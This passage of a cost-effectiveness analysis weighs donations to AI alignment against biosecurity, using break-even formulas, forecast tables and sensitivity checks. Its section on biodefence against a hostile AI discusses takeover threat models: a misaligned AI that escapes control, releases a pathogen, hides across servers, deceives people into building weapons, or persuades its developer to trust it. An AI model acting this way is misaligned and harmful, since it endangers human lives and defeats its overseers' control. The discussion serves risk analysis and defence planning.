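Putting that into the formula for B and solving for u gives

required u = 1 + (required B ÷ (h × W) − 1) ÷ s

This example uses a yearly hazard of 0.05%, a ten-year window, an s of 0.8 and an AI risk of 25%. The biological risk without AI help is then 0.5%, which is about what Cotra's 2% would be without a fourfold increase from AI. If k is 10, the required risk is 3.2%, or about 6.5 times as much. A fifth of the hazard stays the same, so the rest must grow 7.8-fold.

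| k | Required biological risk | Required rise in total biological risk | Required u |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10% | 20-fold | 25 |
| 10 | 3.2% | 6.5-fold | 7.8 |
| 16 | 2.0% | 4.1-fold | 4.9 |
| 30 | 1.1% | 2.2-fold | 2.5 |

These inputs favor biosecurity, because a yearly hazard of 0.05%, or 1 in 2,000, is five times the top of the defensible range. The table therefore illustrates how the calculation works and what someone who shares Cotra's view of biological risk should conclude.

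### What the forecasts would support

Forecasters expect strong AI help to multiply the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic by between about two and seven. The estimates from the Forecasting Research Institute and from Parry and colleagues cover accidents as well as attacks, so they can be compared with the required rise in total risk. Their highest estimate, a fivefold rise, would be enough if k were 16 but not if it were 10. Righetti considers only deliberate attacks by individuals and very small groups, so his sevenfold increase is closer in meaning to u. It would also be enough if k were 16, but would fall just short if k were 10. Both increases are far too small to favor biosecurity if k is 3.

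Those forecasts assume nobody adds new safeguards. With safeguards on AI models and DNA orders, the median expert expected the risk to rise only from 0.3% to 0.4%, even if AI enabled half of non-experts to make a virus. If existential risk rose by the same proportion, biosecurity would need a k of about 50.

These multipliers are all for epidemics, and the one for existential catastrophes could be much smaller or much larger. Righetti, for example, estimates that when AI also helps attackers find more dangerous viruses, expected deaths rise about 25-fold, although the chance of an epidemic rises less than ninefold. A multiplier of 25 would be just enough at a k of 3. But he assumes that an average epidemic in that scenario kills 10 million people, well under 1% of humanity, so the estimate is poor evidence about extinction.

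AI help for novices may not be enough on its own for biosecurity to break even. The forecasters answered as though novices cause a third of the risk. If AI helped only novices, it would have to make them 17 times as likely to succeed for biosecurity to break even at a k of 10. In the Hong trial, 6.6% of novices completed the core laboratory tasks without AI, so even if every novice succeeded with AI, the success rate would rise only 15-fold. At a k of 16, about two-thirds of novices would have to succeed with AI, which is roughly a tenfold rise. At a k of 30, about 30% would be enough.

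Novices probably cause much less than a third of the existential part of the risk. If they cause 1% of it, the total would rise by only 14% even if every novice succeeded. No result from a trial with novices could then justify moving money from alignment to biosecurity, and trials with experts would inform the decision far more.

### Which inputs decide the answer

Changing one input at a time in the illustrative case, with k at 10, shows how much each matters.

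| Change | Required u |
|---|---|
| No change | 7.8 |
| AI can multiply all of the hazard | 6.5 |
| AI can multiply half of the hazard | 12 |
| 20-year window | 3.8 |
| 3-year window | 27 |
| AI risk of 10% | 2.5 |
| AI risk of 40% | 15 |
| Yearly hazard of 1 in 10,000 | 40 |
| Yearly hazard of 1 in 100,000 | about 400 |

The share that AI can multiply makes little difference unless it is very small. The yearly hazard is more uncertain than the window, the AI risk or k, though each of those can also change the answer. Clancy estimated yearly risks from the forecasts that superforecasters and experts made in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The experts' figure was 20 times the superforecasters' for deaths and 140 times for extinction. If a donor who trusts the experts needs a u of 5, a donor who trusts the superforecasters needs a u of more than 700. Clancy is inclined to trust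 the superforecasters more.

At the report's working figures of 5 for k and 1 in 100,000 for h, with a ten-year window and an AI risk of 25%, the required uplift u is about 780. No forecast comes close to that. Even with h at the top of its range and k at 30, u would have to be 13. At a 25% AI risk, biosecurity is the better use of money only if h and k are this high and the window is also longer. With a 20-year window, the required u falls to 6.6, which is within the range of the epidemic forecasts.

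A very large u is not absurd if today's hazard is close to zero, as Dickens believes. In that case, though, a donor should add the new danger directly to B instead of multiplying h by u. If AI risk is 25%, B has to reach 1.1% when k is 30 and 6.3% when k is 5.

The working figures give a much lower biological risk than Cotra's. With a fivefold increase from AI, a ten-year window and an h of 1 in 100,000, the risk is 0.05%, a fortieth of her 2% midpoint. It is hard to justify a risk above 0.5%, the result with h at the top of its range, from published evidence alone. A donor who trusts Snyder-Beattie's judgement about future weapons can still accept Cotra's larger figure, and then needs only a high k to prefer biosecurity.

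The table uses the same calculation to show how low the AI risk must be for the next dollar to be better spent on biosecurity. It assumes that AI raises total biological risk fivefold over a ten-year window.

| Yearly hazard without AI | k = 5 | k = 10 | k = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 0.025% | 0.05% | 0.15% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.25% | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2.5% | 4.8% | 13% |
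| 1 in 2,000 (illustrative) | 11% | 20% | 43% |

Someone who puts AI risk at 20% or more should therefore fund alignment for any defensible value of h. Someone who puts it at 2% should fund biosecurity if h is 1 in 10,000. If h is 1 in 100,000, they should fund biosecurity only if k is above about 41. Biosecurity is the clear choice for people who doubt that AI could end humanity's future but take engineered pandemics seriously.

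Comparing risk estimates from people with different standards of evidence can give the wrong answer. Using the superforecasters' low estimate for biology and a worried AI researcher's estimate for AI biases the comparison towards alignment, and the opposite choice biases it towards biosecurity. The tournament's biorisk experts gave a 1% chance of extinction from engineered pathogens by 2100. With k at 5, that estimate favours biosecurity for anyone who puts AI risk over the same period below 4.8%. The superforecasters' estimate of 0.01% favours biosecurity only for people who put AI risk below 0.05%.

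AI risk also tends to be higher when the window is shorter, because a fast takeoff shortens the window and makes takeover more likely. Suppose a fast takeoff means an AI risk of 40% and a three-year window, while a slow one means 10% and 15 years. With the illustrative hazard and a u of 5, biosecurity needs a k of 105 in the fast case and 3.4 in the slow one.

A donor who thinks both worlds equally likely should compare how much good a dollar does in each field on average across the two, rather than choose the field that wins in the slow world, where most of the biological risk lies. Biosecurity has the higher average only if k is at least about 15, because alignment money does so much more good in the fast world. If k is 10, the donor should fund alignment, even though biosecurity would be about three times as good a use of the money if the slow world were certain.

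## What the basic calculation leaves out

The break-even calculation treats the two fields as separate and counts only whether humanity survives. In practice, biodefence might stop an AI that attacks people with a pathogen, and some AI safety work stops human attackers. Work on AI may also affect how good the future is if humanity survives.

### Biodefence against a hostile AI

A misaligned AI trying to take over might use a pathogen, since it can't catch the disease itself. Respirators would protect people from that pathogen just as they would from one released by humans. Snyder-Beattie told 80,000 Hours that defences could also deter such an AI, because a weapon that probably won't work is less useful to it. Cotra's estimate for AI, rather than her estimate for biology, probably includes these attacks.

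Let q be the share of AI risk that would vanish if nobody, human or machine, could use pathogens to cause a catastrophe. Suppose that a dollar of biodefence cuts this part of AI risk by the same proportion as it cuts ordinary biological risk. Biosecurity is then the better use of money when k exceeds

required k = 1 ÷ [(odds of B ÷ odds of A) + q]

With an AI risk of 25% and a biological risk of 2%, the odds of a biological catastrophe are 0.061 times the odds of an AI catastrophe, and the required k is 16. If q is 5%, the sum in the brackets rises to 0.111 and the required k falls to 9.

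Cotra acknowledged that leaving out this overlap tilts the comparison towards AI, but she didn't think the tilt was giant, because bioweapons are only one path to takeover. She is probably right that q is small, but even a small share of the AI risk can be large compared with the risk from biology. For example, 5% of a 25% risk is 1.25 percentage points, which is more than half of the 2% risk from biology.

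The overlap matters most to donors who think ordinary biological risk is low. The table gives the required k for an AI risk of 25%.

| Biological risk | q = 0 | q = 2% | q = 5% | q = 11% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 16 | 12 | 9 | 6 |
| 0.5% | 66 | 29 | 15 | 8 |
| 0.05% | 666 | 47 | 19 | 9 |

The required k is never higher than 1 ÷ q, which is 20 when q is 5%. In the bottom row (the working hazard of 1 in 100,000 a year, fivefold AI help and a ten-year window), nearly all the value of biodefence comes from stopping an AI. The earlier result, which ignored the overlap, was that anyone who put AI risk at 20% or more should fund alignment for any defensible hazard. With the overlap included and a q of 5%, that still holds if k is 5, but not if k is 30.

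### Whether the AI would use another method

The value of q is lower than the share of takeovers that would involve a pathogen, because an AI that can't use one may succeed some other way. If 30% of successful takeovers would use pathogens, and blocking them would defeat the AI in one of every six of those cases, q is 5%. A more capable AI has more alternatives, which makes q lower.

Snyder-Beattie expects a superintelligence to have plenty of options. He worries more about an AI that has escaped from its developer but is not vastly smarter than people. If it expected other companies to build something more powerful soon, it might attempt a biological attack even if the attack were unlikely to succeed.

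In *Thomas Larsen's Shortform*, Larsen makes a rare attempt to estimate this. He reasons that a misaligned AI may be unable to wait to attempt a takeover, because it can't be sure its smarter successors will share its goals. He guesses that a quarter of takeover risk would disappear if no AI tried to take over before AI surpassed top human experts, and that biology accounts for about a third of that quarter. With a 70% chance of takeover, this gives about 6 percentage points of existential risk, which he raises to 8 to allow for attacks by later systems. Dividing 8 by 70 gives a q of about 11%.

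Larsen calls these numbers rough and expects that further debate would change them substantially. One reader replied that a political route looks easier than using a pathogen, because the AI would only need to persuade its company or government to trust it more than later models. To use a pathogen, it would have to escape control, build the weapon, and keep enough human followers alive to rebuild, perhaps through a nuclear war.

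Another commenter questioned whether the AI would be in such a hurry. If people devoted 3% of their resources to safety and failed to align an AI, the AI could devote 50% to aligning its own successor. On the commenter's assumptions about how hard the problem might be, that would be enough about 60% of the time. The AI could then wait, and the 8 points would fall to 2 or 3, for a q of 3% or 4%. A q of 5% is therefore a reasonable working figure, nearer to the sceptics' estimates than to Larsen's.

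Biodefence may also work less well against an AI than against people. Snyder-Beattie said an AI might also use cyberattacks or drones, and that one hidden across many servers could keep attacking, or trick people into making the next weapon by telling them it was a cure. More people would have to leave home to fight it, so a stockpile for essential workers might be too small. If the defences cut the AI part of the risk by only half as much as the human part, a q of 5% counts as 2.5%, and the required k at Cotra's midpoints is 12.

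### Work that belongs to both fields

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading AI companies, describes technical misuse safeguards as developers' measures to stop users getting harmful help from a model. These include filters that block dangerous requests. They reduce biological risk but don't give an AI better goals, so they aren't direct alignment work, even though AI safety teams often build them. Tests of whether a model can help make a weapon are similar. Some other work serves both biosecurity and alignment. For example, good security around a model makes it harder for terrorists to steal the model and harder for the model to escape.

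Specialists also recommend measures that span AI and biosecurity. According to Federation of American Scientists (2026), experts at a January meeting favoured layers of defence, from model safeguards and checks on DNA orders to monitoring and preparation for an outbreak. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) reports that RAND's plan similarly requires action from government, scientists, the public health sector and technology companies.

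How a donor classifies safeguards can reverse the answer. Suppose, for illustration, that $1 million has the effects below, with an AI risk of 25%, a biological risk of 2% and no overlap from q.

| Grant | Cut in AI risk | Cut in biological risk | Gain in the chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | 0.01% of it | none | 24.5 in a million |
| Respirators | none | 0.05% of it | 7.5 in a million |
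| Misuse safeguards | none | 0.2% of it | 30 in a million |

A donor will conclude that biosecurity beats AI safety, or the reverse, depending on which field they count safeguards under. They should make the same grant either way, so it is better to treat safeguards as a separate option than to argue about the label.

How misuse work is classified also affects k. If $300 million of the roughly $1.5 billion that philanthropists give to AI safety paid for misuse work, excluding that work would lower the ratio of AI safety to biosecurity spending from 6 to 4.8, and counting it as biosecurity would lower the ratio to 2.2. Some work that fits both categories is already counted as biosecurity, since Snyder-Beattie's team pays for research on guardrails for AI models.

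The 0.2% in the table could be far too high. Respondents to the Forecasting Research Institute survey estimated that safeguards on models and DNA orders would together remove most of the extra epidemic risk from AI, but AI companies would pay for much of that work, and a donor should count only what the grant adds. Safeguards also have limits that money may not overcome. *AI will make biological extinction risks worse before it makes them better* points out that developers must close every loophole, because an attacker needs only one, and that at least one competitor will probably do this badly.

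Direct alignment work might also reduce biological risk, because trustworthy AI could help people build defences sooner. This hardly affects the comparison, because there is so much less biological risk than AI risk to cut. Even if every alignment dollar cut both risks by the same proportion, the required k would rise only from 16 to 17.

### How good the future is

Eli Lifland, an AI forecaster, objected to Cotra that comparing chances of catastrophe leaves out much of what is at stake in AI. Work on AI could also make a surviving civilisation better, prevent extreme suffering, or stop a small group from using AI to seize power. He also suggested, as a general rule, working on whatever will most affect the future, especially if it may arrive soon.

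The size of this correction depends on what the grant pays for. At Cotra's midpoints, a grant that cuts AI risk by 0.1% of its current level raises the chance of survival by about one part in 3,000. A grant that made surviving futures one part in 3,000 better on average would do as much good without reducing extinction risk. If one AI grant did both, the required k would double, to 33 without the overlap or 18 with a q of 5%.

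Extreme suffering could make the correction larger. Some futures may be worse than extinction, so preventing one can do more good than preventing extinction. If a terrible future is as bad as a good future is good, getting the good future instead of the terrible one does twice as much good as getting it instead of extinction.

A permanent seizure of power would count as an existential catastrophe, so the simplest approach is to add that risk to A. If this raised AI risk from 25% to 30%, and money could reduce the extra risk as easily as the rest, the required k would rise from 16 to 21. But alignment research aims to make AI do what its developers intend, which offers little protection if the developers are the ones seizing power. Lifland's point is therefore a better argument for legal limits and outside oversight than for alignment research.

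Cotra replied that people who care about these issues and are well suited to them have a much stronger reason than most to choose AI. But she said the vast majority of generalists in AI work on takeover or ordinary misuse, which makes their work fairly comparable to biosecurity. That seems right, and it applies to grants too. A donor who funds research on preventing takeover can't justify the grant by the value of preventing coups. Lifland's general rule is weaker than his specific examples, because AI could determine almost everything about the future even if another dollar would change very little of it.

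### When the inputs could be wrong by a factor of ten

The highest plausible values of h and k contribute most to their averages. If h has a 25% chance of being 1 in a million, a 50% chance of being 1 in 100,000 and a 25% chance of being 1 in 10,000, its average is 1 in 33,000. More than four-fifths of that average comes from the highest value. If k is 1, 5 or 25 with the same probabilities, its average is 9.

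If h and k are independent, there is a one in 16 chance that both take their highest values. That case accounts for 57% of the expected reduction in ordinary biological risk. A donor can therefore think biosecurity is very probably the worse choice and still have to take it seriously.

With an AI risk of 25%, though, even the extreme values don't change the answer. With fivefold AI help over a ten-year window, the average hazard gives a biological risk of 0.15%. To match alignment, biosecurity then needs a k of 18 if q is 5%, and 220 if q is zero. Since the average k is 9, the next dollar does about twice as much expected good in alignment even when q is 5%.

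Averaging k is safe only if the uncertainty is about biosecurity. Suppose a biosecurity grant certainly does one unit of good, while an alignment grant does either 0.1 or 10 units, with equal probability. Biosecurity is then either ten times or a tenth as good as alignment, so k averages about 5, which favours biosecurity. But the alignment grant does about 5 units on average, compared with one for biosecurity. A donor should average the good each grant does before comparing them.

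The extreme values also have the least evidence behind them. If the donor lowers the chance that h is 1 in 10,000 from 25% to 10%, and raises the chance of the middle value by the same amount, the average hazard falls by almost half. The average therefore depends more on how much the donor trusts a few worried experts than on the precise middle estimate.

Uncertainty alone is not a reason for a small donor to split a grant between the two fields. A small grant barely changes how much good the next dollar does in either field, so all of it should go to the field where it is expected to do more good. A donor who splits the grant to be sure of helping somewhere accepts a lower expected chance of survival.

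Large funders should split their money between the two fields, because each field's returns fall as it grows. If returns are logarithmic and the required k is 9, the best ratio of AI spending to biosecurity spending is 9 divided by biosecurity's relative tractability. Of the $1.75 billion a year that philanthropists give the two fields, biosecurity should get $175 million if it is as tractable as AI safety, and $625 million if it is five times as tractable. A funder who thinks these two cases equally likely should treat biosecurity as three times as tractable and aim for it to get about $440 million a year, well above the present $250 million. A large funder might therefore add to biosecurity in stages while checking whether the field can spend the money well.

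### What a better estimate is worth

Research can be worth a lot to a donor even if it probably won't change their decision. Suppose a donor has $100 million, and each million does one unit of good in alignment. In biosecurity, there is a 10% chance that each million does four units and a 90% chance that it does 0.2. The average is 0.58, so without more information the donor should fund alignment. A study that revealed which case was true would raise the expected good from 1 to 1.3 units per million, so it would be worth up to $23 million. If the study detected the four-unit case only half the time, and never indicated it falsely, it would still be worth up to $13 million.

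The study's result has to be able to change the decision, and another trial with novices probably wouldn't do that. Even if a fivefold uplift for novices doubled existential risk from 0.05% to 0.1%, roughly the increase that Parry and colleagues' forecasters expected for outbreaks, the required k would fall only from 19.4 to 18.9 when q is 5%. Trials with more skilled people could matter more. Richard Moulange told Wiblin that the field has been too fixated on novices and that the real danger comes from actors in the middle of the skill range.

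Evidence about k may be the easiest to get. Snyder-Beattie admitted that he had never worn his respirator for a full working week, and that much of his team's plan had been worked out only on paper. Testing whether workers can keep respirators on through their shifts would be much cheaper than a national stockpile, and a bad result could save a donor from a very large mistake. Better evidence about q would be just as useful, but researchers can't get it by running a trial of an AI takeover.

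Waiting for the trial results before paying for any defences would leave people without them for part of the dangerous period. At the Federation of American Scientists meeting, participants heard that poor data make it hard to set a credible baseline for AI's effects, yet many were confident that people could already reduce the risk meaningfully. A donor who agrees can pay for the trial and a modest first order of respirators at the same time, and place the large order only if the respirators pass.
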